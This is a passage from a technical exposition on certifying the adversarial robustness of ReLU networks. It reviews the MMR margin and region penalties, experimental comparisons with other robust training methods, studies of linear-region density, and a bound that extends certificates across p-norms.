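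Doubling the output weights and biases doubles both the lead $f_y-f_s$ and its slope, so $\bar d_D$ stays the same. Doubling a hidden unit's weights and bias likewise leaves the distance to that unit's hyperplane unchanged. Training therefore cannot reduce the margin penalty just by scaling up the scores, although this can reduce the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

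The thresholds influence which of the two distances ends up smaller. If $\gamma_D<\gamma_B$, the penalty pushes activation boundaries out to $\gamma_B$ but decision hyperplanes only to $\gamma_D$. More inputs then have $d_D\le d_B$, and the theorem gives their exact radius. Croce and colleagues point out this option, but equal thresholds worked best in their grid search, which they repeated for every dataset and architecture. The best values were usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius $\epsilon$ at which they measured robust error.

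Equal thresholds suit that goal because a certificate at $\epsilon$ requires both distances to be at least $\epsilon$, so increasing only the larger one doesn't help. The thresholds probably need to exceed $\epsilon$ because many training inputs don't reach them, and test inputs, which the penalty isn't applied to, do somewhat worse.

### Moving many hyperplanes at once

The minimum in $d_B$ has a practical drawback. At each training step it passes a gradient through only one unit per input, the one with the nearest hyperplane, while a hundred others may be almost as close. Croce and colleagues therefore train with an average over several hyperplanes:

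$$\mathrm{kMMR}(x)=\frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{d_B^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big\}+\frac{1}{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D}\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big\}.$$

Here $d_B^{\,i}$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest activation hyperplane, and $\bar d_D^{\,i}$ is the signed distance to the $i$-th nearest decision hyperplane. The training loss is the average of $\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{kMMR}(x)$ over the training set, where CE is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

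Over 100 passes through the training data, $k_B$ decreased linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden units. With 1,024 units, about 102 hyperplanes count at first and about 20 at the end. $k_D$ equaled the number of classes, so every rival class counted. The weight $\lambda$ started at a tenth of its final value and reached the full value after ten passes. Croce and colleagues report that the schedules for $k_B$ and $\lambda$ both made training more stable.

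One reason for averaging over several hyperplanes was speed, since each update moves more of them. The average also helps certificates that extend beyond the nearest activation boundary. These certificates have to handle every unstable unit, meaning a unit whose input changes sign somewhere in the ball under test, and most of them work well only when there are few such units. Pushing away only the nearest hyperplane would leave the others where they are.

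Croce and colleagues trained two networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, one with the penalty and one without, and drew their activation boundaries on a plane through three training images of different classes. The penalized network had clearly larger regions.

### Leaving out the region penalty

A penalty on the margin distance alone would be simpler, and Croce and colleagues mention earlier work that used a similar penalty without deriving it from a guarantee. To test whether the region penalty is necessary, they trained networks with and without it on MNIST, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The networks had either one or ten hidden layers, with 1,024 hidden units in total.

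They then computed upper and lower bounds on the 2-norm robust radius of 1,000 test images. The upper bounds came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the lower bounds came from the method in Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). That method allows units to switch inside the ball, so the lower bounds are not the values of $\min\{d_B,d_D\}$. Each cell below gives the value for the full penalty first, then the value for the margin penalty alone.

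| Network | Test error | Average certified radius | Average attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 1.51% / 0.93% | 0.69 / 0.35 | 1.69 / 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 1.87% / 1.21% | 0.48 / 0.20 | 1.48 / 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 11.15% / 12.09% | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 12.82% / 12.41% | 0.64 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 10.22% / 9.83% | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.85 / 1.30 |
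| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 11.73% / 10.32% | 0.68 / 0.13 | 1.18 / 1.15 |

The certified radius was smaller without the region penalty in all six pairs. With the full penalty, the radius was 2.4 to 5.3 times as large in the deep networks and 1.4 to 2 times as large in the shallow ones. The attack bound was higher with the full penalty in three pairs, lower in two and equal in one.

The region penalty made the networks easier to certify, but for four of the six pairs we cannot tell whether it made them more robust. For example, the ten-layer Fashion-MNIST network trained without it has an average robust radius somewhere between 0.13 and 1.15. In both traffic-sign pairs, the full penalty produced the more robust network, because its certified average is larger than the attack bound for the margin penalty alone. These values are 0.69 and 0.63 with one hidden layer, and 0.64 and 0.48 with ten.

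Croce and colleagues say they compared models with similar test error, but the full version had higher error in five of the six pairs, by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger regularization in general. This cannot explain the one-layer traffic-sign pair, in which the full version had both lower error and a larger certified radius.

Another of their results suggests that a network can be made certifiable without the region penalty. They tested the training method of Hein and Andriushchenko, which penalizes the slopes of the score differences and has no term for activation boundaries. On MNIST, with one hidden layer and 2-norm perturbations of up to 0.3, the most certifiable network trained this way had a test error of 1.38% and a certified robust error of 7.2%, compared with 2.40% and 8.8% for MMR. MMR certified more images only when combined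 with adversarial training, which gave a robust error of at most 6.4%.

### The comparison of 2019

Croce and colleagues compared MMR with four other kinds of training. Plain training minimizes only the cross-entropy. In their version of adversarial training, an attack on the current network perturbs half of the images in every batch before the network learns from them. Wong and Kolter's method minimizes a certified bound on the worst-case loss. Given bounds on the input to each ReLU, it replaces the ReLU's graph with the smallest convex set that contains it. This produces a convex set that includes every output an allowed perturbation can cause, and a single modified backward pass bounds the worst loss over that set. Xiao and colleagues train with a loss designed to keep the sign of each ReLU's input stable, so that an exact solver can verify the network faster.

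The table gives results for a small convolutional network under $\infty$-norm perturbations. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 100 units. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each cell lists the test error, then the lower and upper bounds on robust error, all in percent.

| Training | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Fashion-MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Traffic signs, $\epsilon=4/255$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=2/255$ |
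|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.91; 74.0–100 | 9.50; 96.0–100 | 7.11; 63.0–99.5 | 24.63; 91.0–100 |
| Adversarial | 0.82; 3.0–100 | 11.54; 21.5–73.0 | 6.84; 29.5–81.0 | 27.04; 52.5–88.5 |
| Convex outer bound | 1.26; 4.4–4.4 | 21.73; 32.4–32.4 | 15.56; 36.1–36.6 | 38.91; 46.6–48.0 |
| ReLU stability | 1.32; 4.9–5.7 | – | – | 38.88; 50.1–54.1 |
| MMR | 1.65; 6.0–6.0 | 14.52; 33.2–33.6 | 13.31; 49.5–49.6 | 34.61; 57.5–61.0 |
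| MMR and adversarial | 1.19; 3.6–3.6 | 14.50; 26.6–30.7 | 14.88; 38.3–38.4 | 35.38; 47.9–54.2 |

The upper bounds count an image as certified if either Wong and Kolter's bound or an exact solver, limited to 120 seconds per image, could prove its class. Croce and colleagues used the two distances to train the network but did not certify it with the theorem of the previous section, because that theorem's bounds are somewhat weaker. The figures for ReLU stability were published by Xiao and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10 only, with upper bounds from the exact solver alone.

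On all four datasets, the upper bound on error for MMR with adversarial training is below the lower bound for plain training, so the gain over plain training is certain for the images tested. For the 2-norm, the bounds do not establish a gain on the convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, for example, attacks with perturbations of up to 0.1 produced an error of 47.2% on the plain network, while the upper bound for MMR with adversarial training was 53.3%.

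The advantage over adversarial training alone is less certain. Croce and colleagues state in their abstract that MMR improves on it in both bounds. In the table, the upper bounds are far better with MMR, but the lower bounds favour adversarial training alone on three of the four datasets. This may be an artefact of the exact solver, which also finds adversarial examples and finishes much more often on networks trained with MMR. The lower bounds for adversarial training may therefore be further below the true robust error. Only one network in the table, the CIFAR-10 network trained on the convex outer bound, has a certified error (48.0%) below the attack error of adversarial training (52.5%).

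MMR with adversarial training and the convex outer bound each had the lower certified error on two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST the MMR network had both a lower certified error and a test error 7 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified fewer unperturbed images, but its certified error was 6.2 points higher, a difference that Croce and colleagues call slight. For the 2-norm they found the convex outer bound generally superior, but they reasonably advise caution, because the exact solver was too slow for that norm and they computed all the upper bounds with the same convex method that the competing approach optimizes during training.

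On MNIST, MMR with adversarial training had a certified error of 3.6%, below even the lower bound of 4.9% for ReLU stability, although the first figure covers 1,000 test images and the second covers the full test set. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had almost the same certified error, and the MMR network had the lower test error.

These 2019 results on small networks show that a penalty computed from one activation region could at the time compete with training on a convex bound over a whole ball. Later training methods have improved on these results.

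The penalty also encouraged sparsity, which fits the formula for $d_B$. For $\infty$-norm perturbations, the dual norm is the 1-norm, so training can push a hyperplane away by reducing the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries, which tends to set many of them to zero. On MNIST, all the robust training methods produced sparse gradients of the loss, and those of the MMR networks were the most concentrated. Only MMR also kept the filters of the second convolutional layer sparse, which Croce and colleagues think is important for tight certificates.

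### Other ways to enlarge a region

Lee and colleagues, whose aim was stable derivatives, needed a large region distance and had no use for a margin distance. Their penalty ignores the labels. Simply subtracting a multiple of $d_B$ from the loss proved too rigid, because of the minimum over units and the gradient norm in the denominator. They therefore separated the two parts of the fraction. A unit's hyperplane does not move when we rescale its weights and bias, so we may require $|f_j^{(l)}(x)|\ge1$ for every unit. The distance to the hyperplane is then at least $1/\|V_j^{(l)}\|_2$, and a smaller gradient guarantees a larger distance. With the requirement softened to a penalty, they add the following term to the loss:

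$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(l,j)\in\mathcal I}\Big[\big\|V_j^{(l)}\big\|_2^2+C\max\big\{0,\,1-|f_j^{(l)}(x)|\big\}\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal I$ contains a chosen percentage of the hidden units with the largest values of the bracket, and $C$ sets the weight of the requirement. The penalty resembles the loss of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes its distance to the training points, but it is applied to every hidden unit at every input. MMR stops penalizing a hyperplane once it is far enough away. This penalty has no such threshold, so it keeps shrinking the gradients of units even when they are already small.

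Their best MNIST networks were trained with a penalty on all the hidden units, whereas Croce and colleagues narrowed theirs to the nearest 2%. Using all units also permits a shortcut, because the sum of the squared gradient norms over all units equals a sum over input coordinates, which a few randomly chosen coordinates can estimate without bias. With three of the 784 pixels, a training step took 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary step, and accuracy and region distances were comparable to those of the full penalty. MMR can't use this shortcut directly because it ranks the hyperplanes by distance, which requires each unit's whole gradient.

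The penalty raised the median 2-norm region distance on MNIST from 0.0006 to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at 97%. The "97%" distance is fifty times the original but still a tenth of the 2-norm radius of 0.3 for which Croce and colleagues certified their MNIST networks, although the architectures differ. In a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recorded vowels, the penalty made distances about four times larger at equal accuracy and about twenty times larger with accuracy one percentage point lower.

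Gains were much smaller at a realistic scale. Lee and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on photographs of 256 kinds of object. They searched a small ball around each image for the point where the gradient differed most from the gradient at the image. The penalty lowered the median of this largest difference by 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, and accuracy barely changed.

A smoother alternative would draw each input towards the analytic centre of its polytope, the interior point with the largest product of distances to the bounding hyperplanes. The penalty is $-\sum_{l,j}\log d_j^{(l)}(x)$, where $d_j^{(l)}(x)$ is the distance to the hyperplane of unit $j$ in layer $l$. Training keeps the input fixed and moves the hyperplanes. The derivative of $-\log d$ is $-1/d$, so the penalty pushes a hyperplane at distance 0.01 a hundred times as hard as one at distance 1. The region penalty of MMR instead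 pushes equally hard on every hyperplane it counts that is closer than $\gamma_B$, and does not push on those farther away.

The analytic centre can differ from the point with the largest region distance. On the interval from 0 to 1, with one hyperplane at each end, the product $t(1-t)$ is largest at $t=1/2$, which also has the largest region distance. If two units switch at 0, the product becomes $t^2(1-t)$ and the centre moves to $t=2/3$, although the interval has not changed. The region distance there is $1/3$ instead of $1/2$. Redundant hyperplanes can therefore distort a penalty of this kind, even though they do not affect $d_B$.

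Such penalties have also been studied outside work on adversarial examples. Tsay's *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* studies them for ReLU networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimization problem. Each unit that can switch adds an on-off variable to that problem, and standard training doesn't directly control how many of these variables there are.

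### The price in accuracy and flexibility

A network with large linear regions around its training data is less flexible there. Suppose that every training input has a region distance of at least $\gamma_B$. If two inputs are less than $2\gamma_B$ apart, the balls of radius $\gamma_B$ around them overlap. No unit switches inside either ball, so the two inputs have the same activation pattern, and the network applies the same affine map to both. It therefore applies a single linear classifier to any cluster of training inputs connected by steps shorter than $2\gamma_B$.

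The distance between classes also limits how large the thresholds can usefully be. If both penalties are zero at every training input, each input has a certified radius of at least $\min\{\gamma_B,\gamma_D\}$. Certified balls of different classes cannot overlap, so inputs of different classes must be at least twice that distance apart. If some are closer, the network can't meet both thresholds at every input, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and distance to the boundaries.

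Actual networks seem to remain far from the extreme of one linear classifier per cluster. In the ordinary MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the 10,000 test images lay in 10,000 different linear regions. They lay in 9,986 regions in the penalized network with equal accuracy, and in 8,523 in the one that was a percentage point less accurate.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. The one-layer traffic-sign network trained with MMR had large certified radii and a test error of 11.15%, compared with 12.24% for plain training. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues raised the average certified 2-norm radius from 0.02 to 0.16, but the test error rose from 26% to 42%. Wong and Kolter's training gave nearly the same error and certified radius on CIFAR-10, so the large loss of accuracy is not specific to penalties on regions. A heavier penalty does not always increase robustness; on MNIST, the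 network became less robust when $\lambda$ rose from 2 to 3.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), describe the conflict as one between local robustness and the global expressiveness needed for low test error. They counted the ReLUs that provably keep their state under every allowed perturbation in networks trained with several robust procedures. All the procedures produced a significant fraction of such units. Adversarial training increased their number significantly, even though it has no term for activation boundaries. Tjeng and colleagues believe that training for robustness itself makes units stable. If so, any robust training reduces a network's local flexibility, and the region penalty only does so more directly.

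## Which distance sets the limit in trained networks

The region distance is a minimum over all $N$ hidden units, while the margin distance $d_D$ is a minimum over only $K-1$ rival classes. For a given input, a network with 1,024 hidden units and ten classes has 1,024 activation hyperplanes and nine decision hyperplanes. If each were equally likely to be the nearest, $d_D$ would be the smaller distance at $9/1033$ of inputs, or about 0.9%.

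Ordinary training probably lowers this share further. The cross-entropy loss has no term for activation boundaries, but it falls as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, which tends to move decision hyperplanes away from the training inputs.

### The nearest of many activation boundaries

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how the distance to the nearest boundary depends on the number of units. They treat the weights and biases as random, with a joint density, and assume that they are independent. No bias has a density above $C_{\text{bias}}$ at any value, and the average 2-norm of the gradient of any unit's input is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$. For a ReLU network and a point $x$ drawn uniformly from the unit cube, the average distance to the nearest boundary is then at least

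$$\frac{c}{C_{\text{bias}}\,C_{\text{grad}}\,N}$$

for some constant $c>0$.

Their proof estimates the volume of a thin tube around all the boundaries. For $d_B$ itself there is a shorter argument. Fix $x$ and a distance $t$. The hyperplane of unit $j$ lies within $t$ of $x$ exactly when $|f_j(x)|\le t\,\|V_j\|_2$. Since $f_j(x)$ is the unit's bias plus a term that does not depend on that bias, the bias must fall in an interval of length $2t\|V_j\|_2$. On average over the weights, the probability of this is at most $2t\,C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}$. Adding up the $N$ units gives

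$$P\big(d_B(x)\le t\big)\ \le\ 2tN\,C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}.$$

For $t=1/(4N C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}})$ the right-hand side is one half, so the average of $d_B$ is at least $t/2=1/(8N C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}})$.

This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that the distance shrinks as $1/N$. The evidence for that is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST and measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the data. The average stayed roughly between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ from initialization to the end of training, rising at first and then falling. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results.

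For 1,024 units, this range is 0.0004 to 0.0015. Lee and colleagues measured a median of the same order, 0.0006, in their ordinary MNIST network. Croce and colleagues tested their MNIST networks against 2-norm perturbations of up to 0.3, which is at least 200 times any value in this range.

The theorem does not predict the size of these distances. In the experiment the biases initially had a standard deviation of 0.001, so $C_{\text{bias}}$ was about 400. With gradients of norm around 1, the argument above guarantees an average distance of only about $0.0003/N$, more than a thousand times less than the measured values.

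The theorem also allows a large network to have large regions, because training can change the gradients and biases. In the 1,024-unit traffic-sign network that Croce and colleagues trained with MMR, the average region distance, restricted to valid images, was at least 0.69. That is several hundred times what Hanin and Rolnick's experiments would suggest for a network of this size.

### How often the margin distance is the smaller

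Croce and colleagues report the share of test images for which they could compute the exact 2-norm radius. The theorem allows this when $d_D\le d_B$. The share may also include images they solved by searching neighbouring regions.

| Network | Plain training | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
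| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

After plain training, the region distance was the binding term almost everywhere. The shares for the fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are all below the 0.9% that equal chances would give, as one would expect if training moves only the decision hyperplanes away. With MMR, the result ranges from almost no exact radii to almost nothing else. (The text of the paper puts the share on traffic signs at over 98% for the fully connected networks, which does not fit the 94.86% in its table.)

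The dataset matters most among the fully connected networks. A high share can result from a large $d_B$ or a small $d_D$, and the traffic-sign network with one layer seems to have had both. Its average region distance was at least 0.69, compared with about 0.22 for the MNIST network. Its average robust radius was also 0.69, while the radius for MNIST is between 0.69 and 1.69. The traffic-sign network's share of nearly 100% is partly due to a close decision boundary, so it does not mean that this network was the more robust of the two. But we cannot attribute the whole difference to the images, because Croce and colleagues chose the thresholds and the weight of the penalty separately for each dataset and architecture.

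Depth lowered the share in every fully connected pair except the plain MNIST networks, where it was 0.02% at both depths. The one-layer and ten-layer networks both had 1,024 units, which the ten-layer networks split into layers of 86 to 124, so the number of units cannot explain the drop. Closer activation boundaries alone cannot explain it either. With MMR, the average certified radius from the two distances was larger in the ten-layer networks than in the one-layer networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although $d_D$ was the smaller distance less often.

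The convolutional networks have more units, about 4,800 for a $28\times28$ image if each convolution halves the width and height. If every boundary were equally likely to be the nearest, the share would then be about 0.2%. The number of units may be enough to explain the results for the plain networks. But on traffic signs, MMR raised the share to 99.97% in one architecture and left it at zero in another, and a fivefold difference in the number of units is too small to explain that gap.

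Two other differences may matter. Units that share a filter have the same weights, so training cannot move their hyperplanes independently. Croce and colleagues also selected networks whose test error was close to that of plain training. This was harder with convolutional networks, so the selection may have favoured weak penalties. On traffic signs, the convolutional MMR network had a test error of 7.40%, compared with 6.73% for the plain one, and its average certified radius rose only from 0.06 to 0.09, even with a convex bound that allows units to switch. Training directly on that bound did little better, reaching 0.11. The difficulty is therefore not specific to MMR, but these experiments do not show whether it comes from the architecture or from the need to keep test error low.

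### How much of the radius the bound misses

When $d_B$ is the smaller distance, the certified radius may be almost exact or far too small. Croce and colleagues compared this radius with Wong and Kolter's convex bound on the same MMR networks. The convex bound allows activation boundaries inside the ball and, without box constraints, is never worse than $\min\{d_B,d_D\}$. The table gives average 2-norm radii, with box constraints included for the two distances.

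| Network | Two distances | Convex bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.22 | 0.69 | 32% |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.31 | 0.48 | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.56 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.63 | 0.64 | 98% |

Croce and colleagues describe their bounds as slightly worse than the convex ones. That is accurate for traffic signs, but on MNIST with one hidden layer the two distances certify less than a third as much as the convex bounds. Adding adversarial training to MMR gave similar ratios, from 36% on MNIST to 100% on traffic signs, both with one hidden layer.

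The convex bound is also a lower bound. For the one-layer MNIST network, attacks show that the average robust radius is at most 1.69, so the two-distance bound of 0.22 is between 13% and 32% of the true average.

A bound can be good even when few of its radii are exact. The ten-layer MNIST network had an exact radius for only 0.06% of images, but its two-distance bound was about twice as close to the convex bound as the one-layer network's was. If the nearest activation boundary is only slightly closer than the decision boundary, the certified radius is inexact but only slightly too small.

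At the images where Croce and colleagues had an exact radius, it was larger than the convex bound by 14% on MNIST with one layer, about 7% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.6% on traffic signs. The MNIST figure comes from about 20 of 10,000 images. Without the box constraints, the convex bound would equal $d_D$ at any input with $d_D\le d_B$, so much of this excess probably comes from those constraints.

### Exact radii as a test of an attack

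Croce and colleagues checked the Carlini-Wagner attack on the one-layer traffic-sign network against exact radii for 12,596 images, or 99.73% of the test set. Their table of shares gives 99.97% for what appears to be the same network, which would be 12,626 images. They do not explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the comparison.

The attack's perturbations were at least 10% too long for 18.5% of the images, and at least 20% too long for about half of that group. Even if all the others were as short as possible, the average excess would be at least 2.8%. The convex lower bound was within about 0.6% of the exact radius on average, so it was a better estimate than the attack on this network.

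Weak settings probably don't explain why the attack missed the shortest perturbation, since Croce and colleagues used the recommended 10,000 optimization steps and 20 rounds of binary search. The network's local geometry should also have helped the attack. At an input with $d_D\le d_B$, the network is affine throughout the ball that reaches the decision boundary, so the gradient of each score is constant there and points to the solution, apart from the limits of the box. The attack could well do worse at inputs where an activation boundary is closer than the decision boundary, but the two distances don't give an exact radius for checking it there.

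### How densely activation boundaries surround the data

The region distance depends only on the nearest activation boundary. More recent work has measured how many activation boundaries lie near the data and how training moves them.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the density of region boundaries in input space, averaged over the data. To obtain a smooth quantity they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the biases, and derive the approximation

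$$\mathrm{LC}\ \approx\ \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_2\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{f_j(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

The sum covers the hidden units that affect the output at $x$, and $f_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$ before noise is added to its own bias. A unit contributes most if its input is near zero and changes quickly as $x$ moves. The same two quantities appear in $d_B$, as $|f_j(x)|/\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_2$. But because $\sigma$ stays fixed, doubling a unit's weights and bias changes its contribution to local complexity without moving its hyperplane. Differences in local complexity between networks may therefore partly reflect the scale of their weights.

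Patel and Montúfar relate this density to robustness through the network's average gradient norm over the data. They prove that, apart from correction terms, local complexity is at least a multiple of this norm, and that the multiple shrinks as the later layers get steeper. A small gradient makes gradient-based attacks harder but does not rule out adversarial examples in general, and their proof that none exist near a given input covers only networks with one input variable. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, both local complexity and the gradient norm dropped late in training as adversarial robustness rose. They caution that the relation between the two is more complicated in other settings.

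This work set out to explain region migration, which Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They found that during training, the density of activation boundaries falls around data points far from the decision boundary and rises around the decision boundary itself. To measure the density around an input $x$, they pass the points $x\pm r v_p$ through the network, for a small radius $r$ and a few orthonormal directions $v_p$, and count the units whose input is positive at some of these points and negative at others.

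A count of zero would not certify a region distance of $r$, because an activation boundary can pass within $r$ of the image in a direction that the measure does not use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* uses the same measure with only 12 directions and a radius of 0.005 for a fully connected network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels.

That paper proposes a mechanism for region migration. Late in training, a few entries of a network's hidden representation, called massive activations, can grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If such an entry barely changes with the input, it acts as a large bias for the units that receive it. It can increase a unit's $|f_j|$ without increasing the gradient, which pushes the unit's hyperplane away. The paper's distance formula applies inside a layer, but the paper counts boundaries from points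 in input space, or in token-embedding space for language models.

Setting massive activations to zero increased the counts. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations raised the count from 11.65 to 43.09 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations changed both only slightly. But zeroing the largest ones also reduced the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so the loss of stability may have causes other than closer boundaries. The theory behind the mechanism covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but not attention or normalization layers.

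Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, avoid sampling by finding the exact location of every activation boundary on a straight segment between two inputs. They trained networks to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 features, and repeated the experiment with ten splits of the data and five initializations for each split. The main network had two hidden layers of 64 units.

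Training reduced the number of boundaries on segments between two malignant cases by 24%, from an average of about 46, and on segments between two benign cases by 23%. It raised the number on segments between a malignant and a benign case by 19%, from about 71 to 84. On segments between random points unrelated to the data, the number fell by only 4%. In a network with three hidden layers, the changes were largest in the last layer, where the number on segments between two malignant cases fell by almost half.

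These counts are consistent with region migration, though they come from a single small dataset. They also show that ordinary training does little to improve the two-distance certificate. A 24% drop in the number of boundaries along a segment increases their average spacing by about a third, but the median region distance in Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network would have to grow 500-fold to reach 0.3. The increase in boundaries between the classes makes exact radii harder to obtain, because $d_D\le d_B$ requires that no activation boundary be nearer to the input than the decision hyperplane.

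Özkan and Hirsch also checked how often an activation boundary leaves the network's slope unchanged. In all but six of 159,100 measurements on segments, the number of kinks in the output equalled the number of activation boundaries. In those six, the slope changed too little for their numerical test to detect. So stopping at boundaries that leave the slope unchanged was not a source of looseness in these networks.

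## Certifying every p-norm from two of them

Both $d_B$ and $d_D$ depend on the norm, and a radius certified in one norm can guarantee only a much smaller radius in another. For an image with $d$ pixel values, the 2-norm of a perturbation can be up to $\sqrt d$ times as large as its $\infty$-norm, and the 1-norm up to $\sqrt d$ times as large as the 2-norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so $\sqrt d=28$. A certified 2-norm radius of 0.3 guarantees an $\infty$-norm radius of only $0.3/28\approx0.011$, and a 1-norm radius of 1 guarantees a 2-norm radius of $1/28\approx0.036$.

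Croce and Hein showed that the two distances, measured in the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm, are enough for a useful guarantee in every $p$-norm between them. We could instead compute the distances separately for each norm, since the matrices $V^{(l)}$ stay the same and only the dual norms change. But there are infinitely many values of $p$, and training would need a penalty for each one of interest.

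### From two balls to their convex hull

Write $d_{B,p}$ and $d_{D,p}$ for the two distances in the $p$-norm, and let

$$\rho_1=\min\{d_{B,1}(x),|d_{D,1}(x)|\},\qquad \rho_\infty=\min\{d_{B,\infty}(x),|d_{D,\infty}(x)|\}.$$

The 1-norm ball of radius $\rho_1$ and the $\infty$-norm ball of radius $\rho_\infty$ are both centred at a correctly classified input $x$. No activation hyperplane of $Q(x)$ or decision hyperplane of the local map cuts the interior of either ball, so both balls lie on the side of each hyperplane that contains $x$. That side is a half-space, which is convex, so it also contains the convex hull of the two balls. The interior of the hull therefore lies in $Q(x)$, where the local map is valid, and on the correct side of every decision hyperplane.

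It remains to find the largest $p$-norm ball inside the hull. Let $k$ be the whole part of $\rho_1/\rho_\infty$ and $\alpha$ the remainder, so that $\rho_1/\rho_\infty=k+\alpha$ with $0\le\alpha<1$. For $1<p<\infty$, with the $q$-norm dual to the $p$-norm, the result is

$$r_p(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\rho_1}{(k+\alpha^q)^{1/q}}.$$

Croce and Hein prove this by working out which corners of the two balls can span a face of the hull. A shorter argument uses the hyperplanes' slopes. For any hyperplane on the list with slope $w$, let $m=|\langle w,x\rangle+b|$. Its 1-norm distance is $m/\|w\|_\infty$, which is at least $\rho_1$, so no entry of $w$ exceeds $m/\rho_1$ in absolute value. Its $\infty$-norm distance is $m/\|w\|_1$, which is at least $\rho_\infty$, so the absolute values of the entries sum to at most $m/\rho_\infty$.

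Under these two limits, $\|w\|_q$ is largest when the slope is as concentrated as possible, with $k$ entries of size $m/\rho_1$, one of size $\alpha m/\rho_1$ and zeros elsewhere. Its $q$-norm is then $(m/\rho_1)(k+\alpha^q)^{1/q}$. Dividing $m$ by this norm gives the bound, which holds for every hyperplane and therefore for the nearest one.

If $\rho_1/\rho_\infty$ is a whole number, the bound simplifies to $\rho_1^{1/p}\rho_\infty^{1-1/p}$, and otherwise it is slightly larger. For the 2-norm it is roughly $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_\infty}$. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound.

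By the same argument, $\min\{d_{B,p},|d_{D,p}|\}$, computed directly, is never smaller than the hull bound. The theorem therefore cannot improve a certificate in a norm where we already have both distances. It is useful because two calculations cover all the norms in between, and because we can concentrate training on two norms.

### Where the argument needs an affine function

Suppose that we know only that some classifier keeps its class in both balls. A point of the hull outside both balls could then belong to another class, so only the union of the balls is safe. Croce and Hein calculate the exact distance from the centre to the nearest point outside the union. For balls of radius $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$, neither of which contains the other, it is

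$$\left(\epsilon_\infty^p+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}.$$

For MNIST with $\epsilon_1=1$ and $\epsilon_\infty=0.1$, the union guarantees a 2-norm radius of $\sqrt{0.01+0.81/783}\approx0.105$, barely more than the 0.1 guaranteed by the $\infty$-norm ball alone. The hull guarantees $\sqrt{1\times0.1}\approx0.316$, three times as much as the union.

The shortest perturbation that leaves the union changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.001. A general classifier could assign another class to a small region just beyond this point, but an affine classifier could not, because any hyperplane through the point would cut one of the balls. A perturbation that leaves the hull must be at least as long as one that changes ten pixels by 0.1 each.

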